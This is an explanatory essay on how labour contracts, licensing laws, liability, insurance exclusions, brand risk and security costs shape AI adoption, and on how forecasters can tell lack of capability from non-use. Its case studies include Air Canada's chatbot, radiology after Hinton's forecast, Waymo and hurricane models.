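After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters agreed to a contract that limits how studios use AI but doesn't ban it. A studio can't require a writer to use AI and must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio consents. Text produced by AI doesn't count as "literary material" under the contract, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' agreement of the same year required studios to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them.

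These terms let writers use AI for research or rough drafts but remove much of a studio's financial reason to replace writers. A survey of whether writers use AI could therefore show high adoption with little change in employment. The writers' contract was due to expire on May 1, 2026, so a forecast of studios' use of AI in 2027 should start from the terms that replaced it.

Licensing laws usually have no such date. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that prohibits offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work and some other support, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. Oregon passed a narrower law the same year that bars AI from using titles such as "registered nurse". It doesn't by itself stop a hospital from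 giving some of a nurse's tasks to software.

A law like the one in Illinois can keep AI therapy out of clinics more easily than it can stop someone from discussing a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot at home. Forecasters asking whether "AI provides therapy" in Illinois therefore need to specify whether they mean licensed clinics, products sold as therapy, or any conversation about a person's troubles.

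Licensing limits how far the price of a service can fall when a professional may use AI but must approve the result. Suppose a job takes a professional an hour, and AI can do everything except a ten-minute review that the law requires. AI then cuts the professional's time by five-sixths. Further improvements in AI save no more of that time unless they shorten the review or lead legislators to drop it. The accountants at Crete who correct AI-drafted tax returns work in a similar way, though their firms may want the review even if the law doesn't require it.

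### When an objection is evidence about ability

Workers have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also know things about the work that a developer may have missed. If a crane operator says that sensors fail in fog, engineers can test that claim. If it is true, the automated crane can't yet do the whole job, and forecasters should push back their capability date as well as their adoption date. They should give much less weight to a general statement that machines are unsafe, from a union or anyone else, if it comes without details.

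Safety seems to be a reason to automate docks. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that managers who have automated their terminals named safety as their most important reason, ahead of lower costs. One operator told GAO that its terminal used to have two or three injuries a month and had had none in the months since it installed automated yard cranes. That is a short period at a single terminal, and the International Transport Forum found little solid data showing that automation makes ports safer overall. Still, moving people away from heavy machinery would plausibly reduce injuries.

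The wording of a rule can show whether better technology would satisfy it. The dock contract bans remote ship-to-shore cranes no matter how safe or fast they are, so no test result would lift the ban before 2030. If a law instead required a human driver only until trucks reached a stated crash rate, forecasting when the requirement would end would mean forecasting when trucks could reach that rate.

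## Liability, insurance and brand risk

An institution may turn down AI even when no union or law stands in the way and the system makes fewer mistakes than its staff. To the institution, the cost of a case includes the cost of getting it wrong:

expected cost per case = running cost + error rate × loss the institution bears per error

Suppose a lender has to check the documents that come with loan applications. An employee costs $10 per application and makes a mistake in 2% of applications. Each mistake costs the lender $200, so the total is $14 per application (10 + 0.02 × 200). An AI system costs $1 per application and makes a mistake in 1% of applications, but each mistake costs the lender $1,500, so the total is $16 per application (1 + 0.01 × 1,500). The lender keeps its employees, although the AI is cheaper to run and makes half as many mistakes.

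The lender's customers might prefer the AI. If each mistake does $2,000 of harm to a customer, employees do an average of $40 of harm per application and the AI does $20. The lender pays for only part of that harm, and in this example it pays for a larger share when the AI is at fault.

The AI becomes the cheaper choice once the lender's loss per AI mistake falls below $1,300. A change in law or insurance can bring that about without any change in the AI:

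| Situation | Employee | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The lender bears the whole $1,500 | $14 | $16 |
| A new law makes the AI's developer pay half | $14 | $8.50 |
| The lender's existing insurance pays everything above $500 per mistake, at no extra charge | $14 | $6 |
| The insurer excludes AI when the policy comes up for renewal | $14 | $16 |

A slightly better AI would also change the decision. With mistakes in 0.8% of applications instead of 1%, it would cost $13.

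### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, a rule stated on another page of its website. When Moffatt claimed the difference between the fares, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

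In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

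A higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had sued a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot wrongly described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, a contractor had built it, and its training texts contained no such error. The court still treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. It noted that the company evidently had control, since it had easily stopped the false answers afterwards with a new instruction and a keyword filter.

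The ruling in Hamm isn't final, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision yet in the United States. But California has passed a law barring companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

The law firm DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving toward strict liability, under which a company pays for its chatbot's false statements however careful it has been. But the Canadian tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, so a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly might still have a defense.

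Courts have also held AI companies liable for the output of their own products. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* describes a temporary injunction from a Munich court over Google's AI search summaries, which made false statements about two publishers. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

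These rulings mainly hurt companies that had hoped to pay nothing for their AI's mistakes. They don't by themselves explain why a company would fear those mistakes more than an employee's. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI as an agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is liable for errors by the writers it hires. If courts did that and nothing else changed, an AI mistake would cost the lender the same $200 as an employee's, and the AI would cost only $3 per application.

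Scale is a better reason for caution. An employee who misremembers a refund policy misleads only the customers he serves, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If a thousand passengers had relied on the answer Moffatt received and lost as much money, the damages would have been about $650,000. Expected cost per case doesn't reflect this risk, because it treats a thousand separate small losses as equal to one large loss with the same total, even though a small firm might survive only the small losses.

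### Radiologists who overrule AI

In medicine, the loss from an error depends partly on what jurors think of a doctor who used AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

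| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the case didn't mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It had also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It had also missed the bleeding, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About a third |
| It had found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI is therefore in more legal danger than one who never had it. But a good AI also reduces the number of errors that could lead to a lawsuit, so a hospital that uses one can still lose fewer cases. Suppose a hospital's radiologists would miss 100 bleeds without AI, and every miss goes to court. On the experiment's figures, the hospital would lose about 56 cases. Now suppose an AI flags 60 of those bleeds, and the radiologists accept 50 of the warnings and reject ten. The hospital would then lose about 28 cases,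 half as many as before: about 20 of the 40 in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, and seven or eight of the ten in which the radiologist overruled the AI.

The individual radiologist still has good reason not to be one of the ten. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says this encourages radiologists to agree with AI even when they doubt it. Patients then face unnecessary tests and worry, and health care costs rise.

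Hospitals can reduce their liability risk by changing how radiologists use the AI. *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) describes a later experiment with 282 participants. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. If one scan in 10,000 led to a lawsuit, losing it cost the hospital $1 million, and the extra reading cut the chance of losing by the same 22 percentage points, reading every scan twice would save about $22 per scan (0.22 × $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). It would be worth doing only if the radiologist's extra time cost less than that.

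Some legal scholars had expected liability to discourage doctors from following AI, because the law tends to favor standard care and AI may recommend something else. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Americans and extended it to Germany. Its participants, surveyed in 2023 and 2024, included 248 German physicians. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, while in Germany judges decide, relying heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

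Each participant read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans' average rating was 5.45 if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German physicians' averages were 6.03 and 5.31.

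Doctors who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose also gave an unusual one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rejecting the advice from the effect of the dose. A cleaner test compares doctors who gave the same dose with and against the AI's advice. Among Americans, following the advice raised the rating by 0.42 points for both the standard dose (from 5.03 to 5.45) and the unusual dose (from 4.74 to 5.16). The effect was weaker among German laypeople, and almost absent in that group for the unusual dose.

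These results make it less likely that fear of lawsuits will stop doctors from following AI once they have it. They can't show whether buying the AI raises a hospital's risk, because every version of the story involved a system the hospital already used routinely. Most real malpractice cases also settle out of court.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Liability matters less to an institution if an insurer pays. Traditional business policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover its mistakes by default. The industry calls this "silent" coverage. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that insurers are now defining what they cover, more often by excluding AI than by explicitly covering it.

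The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower version removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies to products and completed work. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which could describe almost any modern chatbot.

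The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies even if a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

The effect of an exclusion depends on the type of policy. Moffatt's overpaid fare was a purely financial loss, so the ISO exclusions would probably not matter in a case like that, but an exclusion like Berkley's might. Losing coverage for bodily injury would matter more to a hospital or a factory.

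As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers were using the ISO exclusions, not even Joe Lam, who helped write them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most lines of coverage. But she thinks some insurers will hesitate because they could lose customers over strict exclusions, and others will cover AI for an extra premium.

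Being able to insure against AI mistakes for an extra premium may not change an institution's decision. If an insurer covers everything above $500 per AI mistake, it should expect to pay the lender $10 per application (0.01 × $1,000), and it must charge more than that to profit. With a premium of $11, the AI costs $17 per application (1 + 11 + 0.01 × 500), compared with $16 without insurance. The lender might still buy the policy to protect itself against a disaster, but its average cost falls only if the insurer charges less than the lender expects to lose. Silent coverage lowers the average cost because the insurer hasn't yet charged for the risk. A forecaster should therefore find out what a firm's current policy covers and when it expires, as well as whether AI insurance is on sale.

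### What companies did after their reversals

The loss per error also includes damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to price. When a company announces that it is pulling back from AI, it can be hard to tell whether the AI worked badly or the company feared a backlash.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* (PYMNTS) quotes him giving a second reason, that "from a brand perspective" customers had to know they could always reach a human.

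Many headlines presented this as a retreat from AI, although Klarna had only two people working under the new arrangement at the time. A week later, Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO* that the chatbot was now doing the work of about 800 agents and handling two-thirds of customer service chats. Klarna wanted people for the more complicated conversations, which it had previously outsourced. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another AI assistant for customers.

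So Klarna's use of AI grew during its supposed reversal. Someone who had correctly predicted that the company would hire human agents in 2025 would have been wrong to conclude that its chatbot would do less work.

The chatbot's quality is harder to judge. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, but if the agents handled harder problems, this doesn't show that the chatbot was as capable. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested it in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly passed him on to a human.

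McDonald's more plausibly stopped because of poor performance. It ended a three-year trial of AI ordering at its drive-throughs in 2024. Ivanova mentions two errors, an attempt to add bacon to ice cream and an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets for one customer. Replacing a spoiled sundae costs little, but a funny mistake can reach millions of people online. Here the embarrassment came from the errors, so a more accurate system would have reduced both. When it ended the trial, McDonald's said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its restaurants' future.

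Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, was criticized over an announcement, not a malfunction. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. After an angry public response, he wrote that he didn't see AI as replacing employees and that the company was still hiring, but he kept the plan to use AI. More accurate AI would have done little to calm people who objected to replacing contractors, and might have worried them more.

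The German clinic company also kept its chatbot. It switched the chatbot off after the consumer association complained, had it corrected, and then started using it again.

Of these four companies, only McDonald's stopped using its system. Backlash seems to have changed what Klarna and Duolingo said, and whom Klarna's customers could reach, more than how much AI either company used. But these are famous cases of companies that had already committed to AI. A bank that decides against a chatbot because it fears bad publicity doesn't make the news, so a list of public reversals probably understates how much brand risk delays deployment.

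Reputation can also push companies toward AI. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the promised return.

### When a more capable system is riskier to install

In the lender's example, better AI always lowers the expected cost, because it makes fewer mistakes and each mistake costs the same. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a case in which better AI can raise the cost. A more capable system can do more valuable work, but that work often requires access to more data and permission to take more actions. A hacker who takes control of the system can therefore do more damage.

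In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d) to maximize its profit:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is the level of deployment, θ is the AI's capability, and μ is how well the firm is organized to use it. Capability and organization together determine the benefit of deployment, while α²/2 is the rising cost of reorganizing work. The chance of a breach is α / (α + d), which grows with deployment and shrinks with security spending, d. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ is higher for firms with more to lose. The important assumption is that damage grows in proportion to capability.

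If λθ is greater than 1, some spending on security is worthwhile, and the best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). A rise in θ increases both the benefit and the security burden, 2√(λθ). For a firm with λ above 1, the burden grows faster than the benefit until θ reaches λ, so the firm deploys less as AI improves. Beyond that point, it deploys more as AI improves further.

Choi illustrates this with values of λ based on IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in each industry. The average across industries was $4.88 million in 2024, which Choi sets equal to 1. Health care, at $9.77 million, gets a value of 2, and retail gets 0.71. With μ set at 2, the best levels of deployment are:

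| Capability of the AI (θ) | Retail | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

In Choi's model, a hospital that replaced an old system of capability 0.5 with one of capability 2 would reduce its profit from 1.13 to 0.50. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap". The hospital would gain from an upgrade only if the new system's capability exceeded 4.5, nine times that of the old one. In Tewari's real-option model, a firm delays because it expects better AI later, whereas Choi's hospital turns down better AI that is already on sale.

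Choi stresses that these numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how much AI hospitals will use. No dataset records how much authority organizations give to AI systems of different capability. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This makes the assumption that privileges grow with capability plausible but doesn't show that it's true. The model also leaves out how more capable AI might help a firm defend itself, and competitors might force a firm to upgrade even when upgrading is the worse choice in the model.

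The effect disappears if the firm can limit a more capable system to the access the old one had. A hospital could let a new model read only the records it needs for one task and require a person to approve any change. Better access controls could then widen deployment even if the AI didn't improve, much as a change in liability law could for the lender.

A hospital that deploys cautiously may still deploy more than is good for society. Patients and business partners also suffer when hackers break in, and the hospital doesn't pay for all of that harm. When Choi adds these losses to the health care example at capability 2, assuming that outsiders lose 1.5 times as much as the hospital, the best level of deployment for society falls from 1.00 to zero.

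## What non-use reveals about ability

A hospital that doesn't use an AI system may be worried about lawsuits, hackers or its own staff, or it may have found that the system doesn't work. An outsider often can't tell which. A forecaster estimating what the system can do therefore has to decide how much the hospital's choice should change her estimate. She can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

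### Updating on non-use

Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that the system is capable of the job. Once she learns that the hospital doesn't use it, the chance becomes:

P(capable | unused) = P(capable) × P(unused | capable) / P(unused)

The bottom term, P(unused), adds up the two ways this can happen: the system is capable but something keeps the hospital from using it, or the system is incapable. Assume the hospital would leave an incapable system unused 99% of the time. Assume also that cost, law, habit and other obstacles would keep a capable one unused 80% of the time. Then P(unused) is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.895, and her estimate falls only to 0.40 / 0.895, or about 45%. With weaker obstacles it falls much further:

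| Chance that obstacles keep a capable system unused | Estimate that the system is capable, after non-use |
|---|---|
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

Non-use is evidence that a system lacks an ability only when there are few other obstacles to using it. If a law bans the system and everyone obeys, it will go unused whether or not it is capable, so an initial 50% estimate that it is capable stays at 50%.

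Each additional hospital without the system is further evidence only if its obstacles are separate from the others'. If ten hospitals each have a separate 80% chance of being blocked, and none of them uses the system, the estimate falls to about 11%. But if one payment rule is holding back all ten, they count as a single observation, and the estimate should stay near 45%.

Use is usually much stronger evidence than non-use. With the first set of numbers, a hospital would adopt a capable system 20% of the time and an incapable one only 1% of the time, so seeing a hospital use the system raises the estimated probability that it is capable from 50% to 95%. This assumes that hospitals rarely adopt systems that don't work, though they did install Epic's unreliable sepsis tool. If they adopted 10% of incapable systems, use would raise the estimate only to 67%.

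The hard part is estimating the strength of the obstacles without assuming the answer. One approach is to look at how often similar institutions fail to use technology they want. In England, about a third of the hospital trusts that set out to install AI tools for chest diagnosis were still not using them 18 months after contracting should have ended. For hospitals that have made no such plan, a non-use rate of 80% doesn't look too high.

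### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." According to the longer quotation in Inside Story, he thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice.

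The prediction was about what AI would be able to do. The advice also depended on hospitals letting AI replace radiologists, on reading images being nearly all of the job, and on the number of scans not growing too fast.

The advice turned out badly. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff in Rochester, Minnesota, has grown by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to rise by 26% over the next 30 years, or about 0.8% a year. Mayo's staff grew by about 5% a year, so it may not be typical. Radiologists are also well paid, earning an average of $571,000 in the United States in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

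The number of radiologists doesn't measure whether hospitals use AI or whether AI can read scans, because a hospital can deploy a lot of AI and still hire radiologists. Mayo uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

Rising demand could explain this even if the technology works. Suppose reading scans takes half of a radiologist's time, and AI cuts the reading time in half. Each scan then takes 75% as much radiologist time as before. If doctors order twice as many scans, and the rest of the work grows in proportion, the hospital needs 1.5 times as many radiologists. Cheaper and faster reading may itself lead doctors to order more scans.

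Radiologists do more than read images. They discuss results with surgeons, decide which scan a patient needs, guide needles during biopsies and train younger doctors. A model that reads every scan perfectly would not do any of these other tasks.

Two other explanations apply to the narrower fact that AI seldom reports on a scan without a doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared hundreds of AI tools for medical imaging, but most assist a doctor, who remains responsible for the report. American insurers also generally pay for a physician's interpretation, so a hospital that let software work alone could lose income even if the software were better. The legal risk of overruling a correct AI encourages radiologists to follow its advice, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to do without one.

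Limited ability surely explains some of the non-use too. AI has to beat a fairly good standard, since people misread an estimated 3% to 5% of diagnostic images, according to Knowable Magazine. That still comes to about 40 million errors a year worldwide. But a tool that finds one condition, such as bleeding in the brain, can beat a radiologist at that task and miss a tumor beside it. Models can also do worse at a new hospital, where scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. A high score on a developer's own test images is therefore weak evidence that a system could read the full range of scans a hospital handles.

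Demand and the rest of the job probably matter most for radiologists' employment, because they would keep radiologists busy even if AI read images superbly. AI rarely works alone in American hospitals, but nobody can tell from the hospitals' behavior how much of this is due to limited ability and how much to lack of permission. Rules on approval and payment would keep most systems from working alone even if they were capable, which puts radiology near the top row of the table.

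Hinton now says he spoke too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He expects AI and radiologists to do most of the interpretation together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate.

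The ten years are now up. To test the prediction about ability, researchers would need to give AI and radiologists the same ordinary scans, from hospitals the developer had never worked with, and have judges compare the reports without knowing who wrote them. Researchers can use hiring figures to evaluate only the advice, not the prediction about ability.

### Eighteen missed forecasts about driverless cars

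Carmakers' early forecasts about driverless cars failed mainly because the cars couldn't drive well enough. Permission to operate became the main obstacle only later, and only in some places.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of the forecasts should have come true by the end of 2025, some as long as seven years ago, but none had.

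Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, when many readers thought him very pessimistic, and he has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such predictions are easier to get right, because "not before 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. They were still a more useful guide than any the executives offered.

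| What Brooks predicted for driverless taxis in the US | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and time of day | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Services in ten major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo was in five cities at the end of 2025 and 15 by October 2026, but not with such cars |
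| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Still open, but Brooks has already scored it as correct |
| Pickup and drop-off anywhere within an area of a major city | 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025 |

On a plain reading, the first prediction was slightly too pessimistic and the last was wrong by about eight years. Brooks doesn't accept this, because Waymo's cars can ask people in a control center for help, and in 2018 "driverless" meant they wouldn't need to. He acknowledges that the San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032, but he doesn't consider it the same achievement.

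Whether the cars have this capability therefore depends on how much help is allowed. California's figures for July to September 2026 suggest that they need help much less often than every few miles, which is how often people believe they need it, according to Brooks. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops at which the remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). This count may leave out questions that the team answered while the car kept moving.

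Self-driving cars that rarely need human help can still cause trouble if many need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat each one as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. A taxi driver would have managed these intersections without a control center, so the power cut revealed a limit in the cars' ability that was not visible in normal conditions.

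In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks relaxed his definition to allow remote help but still ruled out 50 cities before 2028. He reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could hardly multiply that by five in 2027. Waymo has since grown faster than he assumed. By late October, according to Joshua Hong's *Fortune* article *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), it was in 15 American cities and listed 15 more as next. To reach 50, it would need to grow 3.3-fold in 2027, and its current and listed cities total only 30. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than his arithmetic implied.

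### Cruise and Waymo on the same streets

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, once led the industry. According to Brooks, it was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the center of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 another car hit a person, who then ended up under a Cruise vehicle that dragged them for tens of feet. Brooks says the company wasn't entirely open about this and other problems. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets because they caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and sometimes injured people. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it for good in December 2024.

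California's rules alone can't explain Cruise's disappearance, because Waymo faced the same state rules in the same city and kept going. The companies differed in their cars, their candor and how much money their owners were willing to spend.

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025. In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet by city, which add up to at least 3,600 cars in ten metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year before. The business is still small and expensive. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo may be absent from a city only because it can't yet afford more cars.

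Waymo's safety record is good evidence of ability because it comes from real streets. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo chose the method, though it publishes the data so others can check it.

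The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, published its own analysis in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

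The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a much larger fleet.

### Which years of delay were technical

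Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Technical work took up most of those 11 years. The executives' 18 forecasts failed everywhere, including in states that were eager to have driverless cars. If permission had been the main obstacle, at least a few should have come true in a state with permissive rules.

The years from 2020 to 2024 are harder to divide. Waymo reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. California required several permits, which must have taken some time. But Texas required much less of driverless-car companies in those years, and Waymo reached Austin last, so getting permission can't have caused the delay there. More likely, Waymo was short of cars and money, or thought it would learn more elsewhere.

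Since then the two kinds of delay have alternated, sometimes within a few months. On May 19, 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents, and it began to return only at the end of July. That delay was technical. San Diego is a clear case of waiting for permission. California approved Waymo's expansion there in mid-August, and the service opened on September 1. (Waymo had presumably prepared for the approval, so one can't conclude that it could have opened years earlier.)

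Companies are still waiting for a law that would let them run driverless taxis in Massachusetts, so the lack of driverless taxis in Boston is almost no evidence about whether they work. Their absence from Austin in 2021 was better evidence, though still weak, because Waymo's cars could have been capable of driving there while the company concentrated on Phoenix.

Snow may also explain why Waymo is absent from Boston. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had made no promises about cities that get a lot of snow, so the company might have stayed out of Boston even if the law had been favorable. Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September. If its cars keep running there through the winter, snow will be a much weaker explanation.

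Likewise, only states that don't require a human operator can provide evidence about how well driverless trucks work.

### Hurricane forecasts, where little stands in the way

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts in the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

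Almost none of the usual obstacles to deployment applied. The center's forecasters already compared several computer models before every forecast, so they could add one more without reorganizing their work. Nobody lost a job, the center needed no new law, and a person still signed the forecast. The evidence also came quickly, because forecasters can check a five-day forecast after five days, and one busy season provides many to check. A hospital, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a missed shadow on a scan was cancer.

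The center decided to keep using AI, which is strong evidence that the model was good. If it had dropped the model after trying it for a season, that would have been strong evidence that the model was poor, as in the bottom rows of the table.

But forecasters can use a model without following it. The forecasters here could see DeepMind's predictions, and their official five-day paths were still less accurate than the model's. This may be algorithm aversion. It may also be sensible caution about a model with a short record, since one partial season can make a model look better than it is, and a mistake could leave a city without a warning. Either way, someone who judged the AI by the official forecasts would underestimate it.

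### Telling inability from refusal

The best sign of a system's ability is whether it is used where the rules differ. Suppose the forecaster whose estimate fell to 45% when she learned that a hospital wasn't using a system now looks at a neighboring country with far fewer obstacles. Hospitals there would use a capable system 60% of the time and an incapable one 5% of the time. Her estimate rises to about 91% if they use it and falls to about 25% if they don't. The comparison works only if the job is the same in both places, so a self-driving car's performance in Phoenix can't establish how well it would drive in a Boston winter.

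The timing of adoption also helps show why a system went unused. If use jumps within weeks of a new law, as in San Diego, lack of permission was probably the last obstacle. If use rises with each better version while the rules stay the same, limited ability was probably holding it back. A forecaster can check this only if she has recorded the dates of both rule changes and releases.

Staff sometimes use AI that their employer has banned. If a bank forbids chatbots and half of its analysts use one on their phones anyway, the chatbot must be helping them with something. This doesn't prove that the chatbot could meet the bank's standard, because each analyst chooses the easy tasks and discards the bad answers. Official records will miss this use, so researchers have to ask staff about it in a way that protects their identities. When people who are free to use a tool try it and give it up within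 a month, that is evidence of inability.

The complaint about crane sensors in fog and the objection "It misses small fractures in children" are both testable claims about ability. The objection "Our lawyers haven't approved it" is not evidence about ability, because it would be just as true of a perfect system.

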